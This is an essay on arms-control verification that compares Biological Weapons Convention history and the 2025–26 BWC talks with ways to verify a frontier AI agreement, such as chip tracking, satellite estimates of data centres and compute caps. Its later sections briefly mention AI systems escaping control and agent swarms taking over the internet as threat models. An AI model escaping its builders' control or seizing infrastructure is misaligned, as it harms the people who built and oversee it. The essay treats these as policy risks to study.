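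Visitors could ask to enter any room and talk to any member of staff. The three authors also wanted countries to exchange working scientists for long stays, with their families, and to exchange safety officers, whose job would take them all over an institute. They proposed widening the range of sites that states had to declare and asking for lists of everything the staff had published. At that point, nearly 40 of the more than 100 member countries had filed declarations.

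Such exchanges might have worked well at Biopreparat. Smithson reports that new recruits, who knew nothing of the weapons programme, soon found it odd that they could not talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and noticed unusual security around nearby buildings. A foreign scientist would have noticed the same things within weeks. Neither the restrictions nor the security would have proved that anyone was making weapons, but under a rule against secrecy both would have been violations in themselves.

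The rule covered only declared sites, so the Soviet Union could have left its most sensitive institutes off the list or moved the secret work elsewhere. The remedy was challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspect site at another country's request, but the proposal put these off. Negotiators were then working out such a system for chemical weapons, and the three authors thought starting a second set of talks before they had finished would be impractical.

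By 1991 Moscow no longer refused all foreign inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed on Soviet territory. But in the winter of 1987, by Smithson's account, Gorbachev also approved a five-year plan for new germ weapons that would cost about a billion dollars. He let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles he had decided to give up, which is little evidence of whether he would have let them near weapons he meant to keep.

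More than a year after Pasechnik's defection, the article still treated the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak as unresolved and asked the US and Soviet governments to share their evidence. It criticised Washington for repeating discredited charges and Moscow for withholding access. It suggested that a standing panel of experts could examine such disputes before politicians committed themselves to an answer.

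### The protocol the United States rejected

The 1991 conference did not adopt the proposal but asked government experts to study whether verification was feasible. They reported that some measures would strengthen the treaty, and in 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a binding protocol. At the end of March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text.

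Under the draft protocol, states would have had to declare the sites most useful to a would-be cheater. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and others to clear up doubts about a declaration. Serious suspicions could have led to challenge investigations, including at undeclared sites. In *Allergic Reaction*, a mid-2001 defence of the protocol, Rosenberg says it was meant to raise or remove suspicions so that intelligence agencies would know where to look, rather than to produce conclusive proof of a violation.

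Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued that a state cheating on the treaty would ideally hide weapons work in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If it had to declare the plant and inspectors might visit, he argued, it would probably move the work to a secret site, which is riskier and more awkward.

The new George W. Bush administration rejected the text that July. An internal review had reportedly found 38 problems with it, and Rosenberg discusses three main objections. One was that the text would threaten export controls. She replies that its export provisions were only guidelines that each country could apply as it saw fit.

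Another objection was that the text was too weak to catch cheats. American officials called a treaty "verifiable" if they could detect a violation with high confidence before it became a military threat. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States never expected the protocol to meet that standard, and wanted it to make cheating more complicated. Rosenberg finds it disingenuous to reject the text for failing to meet a standard that nobody had set for it. She adds that American negotiators had weakened the text themselves. They had insisted on loopholes for defence laboratories, ruled out sampling on ordinary visits, and let the host decide what visitors could see.

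These concessions would have helped a programme like Biopreparat, whoever was to blame for them. The final text exempted most pharmaceutical plants from declaration. Biopreparat's vaccine plants and highest-security laboratories might still have had to be declared, but many of its factories might have been exempt.

The remaining objection was that inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. Rosenberg answers that the United States had already accepted more intrusive inspections under the treaty banning chemical weapons, and that American drug companies regularly admit inspectors from their own government and from countries that buy their products. Other countries had held 12 trial visits during the talks, and all concluded that such visits could increase confidence without exposing confidential information. These trials are better evidence about confidentiality than about detection,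 since Rosenberg does not report that any host was trying to hide a weapons programme.

She also applies the protocol to Sverdlovsk. She argues that a challenge investigation there would have been politically feasible, and that the Soviet Union would have had to break the treaty openly by keeping the inspectors out. The attention might have slowed the expansion that followed. Other governments would not have had to rely on American intelligence, because they could have seen the refusal for themselves. In the inequality, an open refusal would mainly have raised r, the chance that other states respond.

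But Moscow might have let inspectors in. Washington did not raise the accident until nearly a year later, and by then, according to an American intelligence report that Smithson cites, the Soviets had bulldozed or resurfaced large parts of the compound. Inspectors who saw only the resurfaced ground might have cleared the site. Their best chance would have been in the surrounding city, where Meselson's team later found its evidence. A challenge inspection in 1980 that included a right to interview the victims' families might have traced the outbreak to Compound 19 without entering it.

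Governments are also reluctant to use the right to demand an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, and in its first 25 years no member requested one. Countries fear that a search will find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused country will demand a search in return.

### When inspections endanger the inspected

A state may have an honest reason for keeping inspectors out. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's weapons to assure its rivals, but not so much that it makes the country easier to attack. Often no arrangement does both. Rivals may then keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal that each kept.

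In simplified form, let **a** be the least openness that would assure the other side, and **s** the most that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

**a ≤ s**

Biological weapons are hard to inspect for two reasons. Dual-use equipment increases the access inspectors need, because satellite images can't show what the equipment is for and inspectors have to examine laboratories closely. Defensive research reduces the access a country can safely allow, because its records show which diseases it cannot protect its soldiers against. Kissinger made a similar point in 1971 when he told Nixon that useful inspections would be very intrusive for the Americans too.

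Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the Gulf War as one of their cases. Inspections thorough enough to resolve doubts about its weapons would also have given Saddam's enemies information they could use against him. He had some grounds to fear this. Part of the germ weapons programme reported to the Special Security Organization, which also protected Saddam, so inspectors who traced the programme's paperwork were getting close to the people who knew where he slept. In the late 1990s it emerged that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

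Meselson and colleagues thought that, with germ weapons, a country gained less over time from keeping its defensive research secret than it would from the reduction in danger if everybody was open. In effect, they thought s was higher than governments believe. This is plausible for a country with a strong conventional army and good hospitals, such as the United States, but less so for a small state with a hostile neighbour.

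The argument explains the American and British attitude to inspections better than the Soviet one. At Biopreparat's institutes, Moscow most needed to hide the violation itself. But the Soviet Union kept foreigners away from nearly everything military, so a Soviet government with no germ weapons might well have refused inspectors too. That weakens Rosenberg's point about Sverdlovsk a little, because a refusal would have raised suspicion but would not have proved a violation.

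### Treaties with inspectors that states still broke

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss a secret weapons programme, as happened in Iraq. Iraq was a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency visited regularly throughout the 1980s. Inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while scientists did secret weapons work in other buildings at the same complex. The agency learned of the programme only after the Gulf War. In 1997 its members approved a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors more access to undeclared places, although each country can choose whether to accept it.

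Syria's breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention differed from the Soviet case because it happened under a treaty with a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined in 2013, while the United States was threatening air strikes after a nerve gas attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. By mid-2014 the OPCW had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Its experts soon found gaps in the Syrian declaration, and in April 2017 another nerve gas attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

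Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for gassing civilians. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate in the Security Council. In 2018 the convention's members voted to let the OPCW assign blame itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a light penalty. The United States and its allies had also bombed Syrian military sites. Syria offered full cooperation with the inspectors only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

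| Case | What inspectors could do | What exposed the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, germ weapons | Nothing until 1991 | An outbreak, then defectors |
| Iraq, nuclear weapons before 1991 | Visit declared sites | Defeat in war |
| Iraq, germ weapons after 1991 | Go anywhere | Purchase records, then a defector |
| Syria, chemical weapons after 2013 | Visit declared sites and investigate attacks | Gaps in the declaration, then further attacks |

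In Syria, exposure was almost certain, yet the government kept using chemical weapons because it was fighting for survival and Russia protected it from the worst consequences. Better inspections would have made little difference at that point. Inspections had helped a great deal earlier, when Syria gave up most of its stockpile under supervision. The 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it surrendered could have killed many more people than the attacks that followed.

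These cases also provide no evidence about governments that considered cheating but decided against it because of the inspectors. Such decisions leave few traces, and defenders of the BWC face the same difficulty when they credit the ban with restraining its other members.

### The BWC talks in 2025 and 2026

After the American rejection in 2001, the BWC's members hardly discussed verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes broad support for the draft conclusions and says that Iran and Russia were the two countries that had objected in recent sessions.

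In September 2025, Donald Trump surprised the other BWC members by telling the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

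The working group failed to finish its report that December. The annual meeting of the treaty's members, planned for 15 to 17 December, lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda. At a lunchtime event that day, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, listed ways AI could help, including filling in the yearly declarations, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. About verification, he said only that it needed new thinking, and he did not connect it with AI. The Trench also reports that the American speakers avoided questions about how to make such a system reliable.

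Software might help inspectors compare declarations with purchase records, which was how UNSCOM caught Iraq. But it could not get them into a closed laboratory, and a cheater would control much of the data the software relied on. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), calls the proposals for using AI to detect germ weapons programmes or verify the treaty "largely untested". Smithson thinks that even a useful AI system would need inspectors to supply concrete evidence.

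CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft. That figure makes them look closer to success than they were, because agreement on single paragraphs lapses if the members do not adopt the whole report, and they were still divided over export restrictions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes these restrictions as deeply contested, because some states want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep their right to refuse exports.

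The draft does not create inspections either, but it proposes a further working group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including binding ones. During the August session, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. Delegates settled most of the wording on what the new group could discuss but had not yet decided whether its work could lead to binding rules.

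The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had chaired the 2022 conference, had warned his colleagues in August that the process could collapse without an agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates by video that the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The group's report goes to a review conference in 2027, and any decision it postpones may have to wait until the next conference, in 2032.

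## What the United States lost by keeping its side of the bargain

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme, but without them the United States kept its promise for 17 years while the Soviet Union broke it. Spring and other sceptics concluded that such restraint does not make a country safer. Testing that conclusion means working out what the Americans gave up and what the Soviets gained by being the only side with the weapons.

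NTI's *United States Biological Overview* reports that the United States finished destroying its germ weapons in May 1972, a month after the BWC opened for signature and nearly three years before it took effect. When President Gerald Ford signed the ratification papers in January 1975, he could say that the country had "already destroyed our entire stockpile" (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). The treaty took away only the freedom to start again, which the United States could regain by using the withdrawal clause. Washington strongly suspected a Soviet breach from 1980 and learned of Pasechnik's account in 1989, yet no president used the clause. Leaving would have caused diplomatic problems, so this proves little, but successive governments do not seem to have missed the weapons much.

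### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969, and Kissinger ordered one the next month. For that review, the President's Science Advisory Committee reported that biological weapons acted more slowly than chemical ones, were less reliable and predictable, and kept less well in storage. The committee saw little use for them on the battlefield and not much more as a deterrent. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a report on one-sided disarmament steps for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, takes much of its detail from Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan's 2009 study of the decision.

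The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. NTI reports that they considered the weapons reliable and an important part of deterrence, and test results supported their view. Project 112, which began in 1961, ran at least 50 open-air trials of chemical and biological weapons and concluded that such weapons could provide a step between conventional and nuclear war, and so help to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the American programme as having "finally reached fruition" just when Nixon ended it. Nixon therefore gave up weapons that his generals expected to work, although one historian whom Bidgood and Revill quote says that military men were generally uncomfortable with them.

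The National Security Council met on 18 November and judged germ weapons' value for retaliation "not great". It chose to keep chemical weapons, partly as a deterrent, and the country also had a huge nuclear arsenal. The State Department historians' *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the meeting as mainly about chemical weapons and whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas. The papers for the meeting included a briefing by the CIA's director on Soviet chemical and biological warfare. The historians did not publish it, so it is unclear how large Nixon thought the Soviet programme was.

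Meselson had a different argument for stopping. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls asking a colonel at Fort Detrick in 1963 why the army made anthrax there. The colonel said it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought the United States should want nothing to do with it for that reason, since a rich country is safest when strategic weapons cost more than anyone else can pay. A CIA report of 1964 found that even many less developed countries faced few obstacles to acquiring some chemical or biological weapons. Meselson later put his case to Kissinger, a friend from Harvard.

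The scientists' committee thought germ weapons were not effective enough, while Meselson feared they were too effective. Both could be right, because germ weapons added little to an American arsenal full of nuclear missiles but could have added a great deal to the arsenal of a country without them.

Public anger also pushed Nixon towards a decision. In 1968 nerve gas from an army test killed thousands of sheep in Utah, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. NTI lists deflecting criticism over Vietnam among his motives, along with encouraging other countries to give up germ weapons. The decision on toxins a few months later suggests how much appearances mattered. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins, and Kissinger's paper favoured banning only those made by living organisms, but Nixon banned them all. According to Statecraft, Meselson recalled more than 50 years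 later that Kissinger had told him the president cared about only one section of Meselson's memorandum, on presidential credibility. That section quoted a newspaper asking how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism".

### Nixon's private opinion of the treaty

Nixon supposedly called the BWC a "jackass treaty." That would be good evidence that he thought he was giving up nothing, but a blog post is not a good enough source for the quote. Bidgood and Revill write that declassified documents suggest he was dismissive of the treaty in private. They cite an editorial note in the State Department's published records but do not quote his words.

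A log survives of a conversation Nixon recorded in his office with Kissinger on 10 April 1972, the day of the signing (Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13*). The log lists topics rather than words, so the insult remains unconfirmed. The two men discussed Nixon's remarks at the ceremony, how the press would cover them, the war in Vietnam, his coming trip to Moscow and a tea for the Soviet ambassador's wife. None of the listed topics concerns germ weapons themselves or whether the Soviet Union would comply, which is consistent with Nixon seeing the treaty mostly as an occasion for diplomacy.

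His public position had been more demanding. In his November 1969 statement, he backed the aims of the British draft but promised to ensure that it included "necessary safeguards". By 1971 his government had settled for complaint procedures.

### What the Soviet lead was worth

From 1972 the Soviet Union had a growing germ arsenal and the United States had none. It is hard to find anything Moscow gained from this. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy or win concessions, and the Soviet government denied having the weapons for as long as it existed. No accepted evidence shows that it used them in war.

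The nuclear balance did not depend on germ weapons either. The Soviet Union already had enough nuclear missiles to destroy the United States, while most of its germ weapons could not reach American territory. A large germ attack on an American ally would have risked nuclear retaliation. The weapons would have been most useful for an attack that nobody could trace. A deliberate outbreak might have caused as much confusion as the accident at Sverdlovsk. But an American germ arsenal would not have helped the United States respond to such an attack, because the difficulty would have been identifying the attacker.

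The Soviet programme did harm other countries. The most serious harm to the United States was that its doctors and soldiers were preparing for the wrong threats. Western governments knew little about which agents the Soviets had chosen, and nothing until 1989 about much of the genetic engineering. The stockpile turned out to contain only conventional strains, so American preparations were closer to the actual threat than they might have been, but nobody in Washington could have known that.

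Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war during the Second World War, argued that a strong defence against germ weapons required the means to retaliate in kind. Offensive work can teach a country about the weapons it might face, but the old American programme would have been a poor guide to the Soviet one. According to NTI, the American programme is not known to have made weapons from plague, smallpox or Marburg virus, and the Soviet programme worked on all three. More years of work on American weapons would not necessarily have produced a vaccine against Soviet ones.

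The CIA later tested a replica of a Soviet germ bomb to study the weapon directly. In a 2003 article that NTI cites, Mark Wheelis and Malcolm Dando argued that this and similar projects might break the BWC. Other governments have used American secrecy about such work to excuse their own secrecy, and Russia has answered American accusations by pointing to the number of high-containment laboratories in the United States.

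Biological weapons accidents also did harm, mostly to Soviet citizens, at Aralsk and Sverdlovsk. In this respect the United States clearly gained from its restraint. Its open-air trials under Project 112 stopped in 1970, and some of the sailors who took part in the trials at sea later said the tests had damaged their health.

After 1991 the danger was that unpaid scientists would sell what they knew, or that dangerous strains would get out of poorly guarded institutes. The United States paid for civilian research by former weapons scientists so that they would stay in Russia and not work for anyone else, and it helped secure the old sites. NTI does not give a total for the spending. The work in Russia ended in 2012, when the two governments could not agree on terms for renewing it.

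Some later American spending on biological defence can't fairly be attributed to the Soviet programme. After the anthrax letters of 2001, for example, the government installed air samplers in more than 30 cities. They had produced 56 false alarms by 2011, and NTI put the cost of a planned replacement at $3.1 billion over five years. The government was worried about terrorists when it installed the samplers, and would probably have bought them even if Biopreparat had never existed.

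### If the United States had kept its programme

All these costs came from the Soviet decision to build, so American restraint was to blame for them only if a continuing American programme would have prevented that decision. The record before 1969 gives little reason to think it would have. Both countries had germ weapons programmes for more than 20 years, and neither country's programme led the other to stop. The secret Soviet decree of 1967 apparently cited American work as a reason to do more Soviet work.

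After 1969, many Soviet officials thought, or at least told their scientists, that the Americans had never stopped their biological weapons programme. Those who believed this already thought they faced the threat of retaliation in kind that Spring wanted the United States to maintain, yet the Soviet programme still expanded. A real American programme might have discouraged officials who believed Nixon and hoped for a one-sided advantage. It would probably have confirmed the others' suspicions and helped General Smirnov ask for more money.

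The Americans had once made a similar mistake. NTI says they built up their programme in the early 1940s because their intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Germany had one. About 4,000 people were working on the American programme by the end of the war. The United States then granted immunity from prosecution to Japanese researchers who had infected prisoners, in exchange for their data.

A continuing American programme would have trained more people and produced more knowledge that could leak. Even without one, American suppliers sent Iraq cultures of the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism between 1985 and 1989. Asked whether more countries would have built germ weapons without the BWC, Meselson told Statecraft that the question was very difficult, but that the main obstacle was that somebody had to decide to have them. An American arsenal would have made that decision easier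 to defend in many governments, because it would have shown that the world's richest country thought the weapons useful.

If Nixon had not renounced biological weapons, there might also have been no treaty. William Rogers, the secretary of state, told him in late 1971 that the convention "stems from your decision" to renounce them (Rogers, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*). Rogers had reason to flatter the president, but the British draft had made little progress before Nixon's announcement, and it is hard to see how the United States could have sponsored a ban on weapons it was still making.

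Renunciation also made false charges easier to dismiss. Cuba has accused the United States of germ attacks 11 times since 1962. In the 1990s it used the BWC's consultation procedure to complain that the United States had introduced a crop pest. Most of the governments that met to consider the complaint thought it was political. They might have been less sure if the United States had kept its anti-crop weapons factory in Arkansas.

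No one can settle this counterfactual, and the Joint Chiefs' case for an option between conventional and nuclear war deserves consideration. If Soviet forces had used germ weapons in Europe, an American president who had none would have had fewer ways to respond. But he would still have had chemical weapons, which the National Security Council kept for much the same purpose.

### What other one-sided steps have achieved

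Bidgood and Revill compare the 1969 decision with two later unilateral steps, one by each superpower. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in American short-range nuclear weapons, a month after a failed coup in Moscow had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet ones.

| Step | Response | What followed |
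|---|---|---|
| United States gives up germ weapons, 1969 | Soviet negotiators soften their position, but the weapons programme expands | The BWC, signed in 1972 |
| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, 1985 | The United States refuses to join in | A joint experiment in monitoring tests, then ratification of two older treaties |
| United States cuts short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | The Soviet Union announces its own cuts about a week later | Cooperation on nuclear security, but still no binding limits on these weapons |

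The 1991 cuts succeeded fastest, partly because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to make them. One Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles at a time of economic crisis. Both countries had also finished modernising their nuclear forces. In 1985, by contrast, the United States was developing new weapons and wanted to test them. Some American officials thought the Soviets had completed their own tests before proposing a halt, and saw the offer as propaganda.

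The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, at a bad time. Its own programme had matured, and Soviet biologists were about to offer their generals a new generation of weapons. The renunciation did bring diplomatic results. By August 1970 American diplomats were reporting signs that Moscow might accept a separate ban on germ weapons, and the Soviet draft followed in March 1971. The Soviet Union went on to sign the convention, but it did not restrain its own weapons programme.

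Bidgood and Revill recommend that a state choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and explain them privately to its rival before announcing them. Bush telephoned Gorbachev before going on television in 1991. In 1969 Kissinger told the British the day before the announcement, but there is no sign that anyone prepared the Soviets. Better preparation might not have mattered. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, said the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances no matter what Washington did to prove them.

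Three cases cannot establish a general rule, as Bidgood and Revill acknowledge, and all three involve the same two countries. Shorter contributions to their study add modest examples. Rabia Akhtar argues that restraint between India and Pakistan has given both countries time and made crises more predictable, without leading to treaties. Dmitry Stefanovich thinks Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, announced in 2019 and since abandoned, slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat while it lasted. Christopher Park suggests that countries could disclose more about their secret biological defence research without negotiating an agreement, which might ease the kind of suspicion that the CIA's replica bomb caused.

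None of these examples suggests that one side's restraint reliably produces restraint by the other. A state considering restraining itself unilaterally should therefore ask whether it could accept the result if its rival did nothing. Bush was willing to make his cuts on that basis, and in effect Nixon was too.

### The condition that made restraint tolerable

The United States could afford to be cheated because it had another deterrent and the weapon was of modest value. Let V be what a weapon would be worth to a country with no other means of deterring its enemies, and k the share of that job its other forces already do. H is the harm the country risks by having the weapon, through accidents and through knowledge that spreads to others. Giving up the weapon makes the country safer, even if its rival keeps one, when

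**V × (1 − k) < H**

The rival's programme matters here only if it changes one of these quantities. In the table all the numbers are invented.

| Invented case | V | k | V × (1 − k) | H | Safer without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons, nuclear power | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Germ weapons, state with weak forces | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 3 | No |
| AI lead of modest value | 20 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
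| Decisive AI lead | 100 | 0.3 | 70 | 10 | No |
| Decisive AI lead, very dangerous systems | 100 | 0.3 | 70 | 90 | Yes |

The second row covers Meselson's worry about poorer countries. The last three cover different views of frontier AI, and in those rows "without it" means slowing down enough to give up the lead.

### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

People who share Amodei's fear of Chinese military dominance think V is very high. A small AI lead might grow, because the country with the better models could use them to build the next ones faster. Germ weapons had no such effect, since a larger stockpile did not make Soviet biologists better at developing weapons.

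If Bauschard is right that a lead in models can be narrow and short-lived, V is modest. Besides good software, militaries need ships, drones and ammunition, which take years to build.

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI improves. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months. If some measure of AI ability doubled every 12 months, the United States would be about 1.5 times as far along on that measure. If it doubled every three months, the United States would be about five times as far along. A slowdown that both countries observed would therefore make each month of lead less valuable, whereas a slowdown by the United States alone would shorten the lead. These ratios don't measure how much military power the extra ability would bring.

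People also disagree about k. Nuclear weapons might protect a country that fell behind in AI, as they protected the United States from Soviet germ weapons, because a rival with better models would still lose its cities in a nuclear war. On the other hand, advanced AI might weaken the nuclear deterrent itself, for example by helping to track missile submarines or break into command systems, neither of which germ weapons could do. Nuclear threats also would not deter a rival from using its lead to steal secrets or dominate world trade, since few governments would risk a nuclear war over that.

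The BWC left medicine and vaccine research legal, so the United States lost almost nothing of civilian value by keeping it. A limit on frontier AI, by contrast, would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. Supporters of a slowdown, however, think H is far larger for AI than it was for germ weapons, because systems that escape control could harm the country that built them first. If they are right, slowing down could be worthwhile even for a country that expected a lead to be decisive, as in the last row of the table.

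A mistake might also be harder to correct with AI than with germ weapons. If the United States had regretted giving up germ weapons, it could have left the treaty and rebuilt them while its nuclear forces deterred the Soviet Union. If AI leads compound, a country that slows down alone might never catch up, but if they disappear as quickly as Bauschard expects, it would be behind only until its next good model.

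## Whether secret AI development would be easier to catch

A country that slowed its AI work under an agreement would need to learn of a rival's cheating within months, before the rival's lead grew too large to close. Western governments took 14 years to learn the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme. A large secret AI project would probably be discovered much sooner, because it would need as much electricity as a small town and tens of thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. But small sites and secret research would be nearly as hard to find as a germ weapons laboratory.

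### Covert AI work and covert germ work

A germ weapons programme can be tiny, as Rhodesia's seems to have been. Training a frontier AI model takes far more equipment. Huawei's flagship AI site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, covers several large buildings. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI.

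Chips also use a lot of power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity measured against a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts day and night. It has to get rid of the same amount of heat, so it needs large cooling equipment outside or on the roof. A large germ weapons plant needs a lot of water, but so do many ordinary factories.

The biggest difference between biological weapons and AI is in the supply chain. A microbe reproduces, so a weapons programme has to obtain a strain only once, and many ordinary suppliers sell the equipment for growing it. Every AI chip has to be manufactured, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, explain that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print these chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of the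 chips, and three firms make the special memory the chips need. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, or probably for some years. China has the strongest reason to escape this dependence, but its newest chip-printing tools are not yet ready for production, according to Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*.

It is harder to say how many people would have to know about a secret AI project. Builders and technicians would know that a data centre existed, but not necessarily what its chips were doing, much as new recruits at Biopreparat did not know what went on in the next laboratory. The researchers would know. But if AI keeps taking over their work, as Amodei fears, a secret project will need fewer of them, leaving fewer people who might talk.

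Forbidden AI work also resembles lawful activity more closely than germ weapons work does. Biopreparat hid in a real drug industry, but a forbidden training run could hide in a data centre that serves ordinary customers and use the same chips. An AI agreement could partly make up for this by capping training compute. Inspectors would only have to measure compute to check the cap, whereas an inspector under the BWC would have to judge what a culture was for.

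Finally, AI development moves faster. The Soviet reserve factories might have needed up to a year to begin production, whereas the owner of an existing data centre could switch it from serving customers to forbidden training without any construction. The results could also matter quickly. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents, which had so far done minimal economic damage, could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

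### Tracking chips from the factory

The most developed proposals start with chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, explains that frontier AI requires computing power, which takes up space, can be measured and comes from few suppliers. It adds that governments can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

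Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which monitors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. By default, governments would refuse transfers to buyers outside the scheme, and any factory the monitors could not track would have to stop production. If this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new ones could go missing later.

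That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belong to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, a million chips would have about 12 times Horinger's capacity, close to that of Colossus 2. Sales records alone cannot yet rule out a very large hidden project. They also do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

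Researchers have worked out the main parts of a tracking system but not the details or the cost. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. American officials could follow chips from Taiwan fairly easily, but they would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips Huawei makes in China. That gap is small for now because, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

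### Finding data centres from outside

The Horinger study shows that outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity without anyone's permission. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of the campus and identified the cooling units on and around the buildings. They used the number, type and size of these units to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much computing equipment they could run. They excluded one of the three zones because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The four remaining buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.

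They also found signs of which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which means the fans were turning. They used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the three working buildings. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

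American analysts could not do anything similar at Stepnogorsk. A count like this can also reassure officials. Soviet officials could believe that the Americans had a secret programme of any size, but an American official who fears that China has secretly pulled ahead now has evidence about one of China's largest known sites.

Still, the top of the range is almost four times the bottom, and the images cannot show what Huawei's customers use the chips for. Huawei was also not hiding Horinger. Smaller sites reveal much less, as the table shows. The last two columns give the time a site would need to reach two amounts of training compute, assuming that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The smaller amount, 10²⁴ operations, is the limit in a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants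 to prevent the premature development of superintelligence.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 10 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plant on a fairly small building | 3 days | 10 months |
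| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Many times more of the same | 7 hours | 1 month |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that a computer program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. A site a tenth of that size could break the Scher limit in a month, so the limit would be hard to police by satellite.

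Electricity records are of limited use for detecting secret AI development, because getting them requires the cooperation of the local power company, and a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some of which can draw as much as 500 megawatts.

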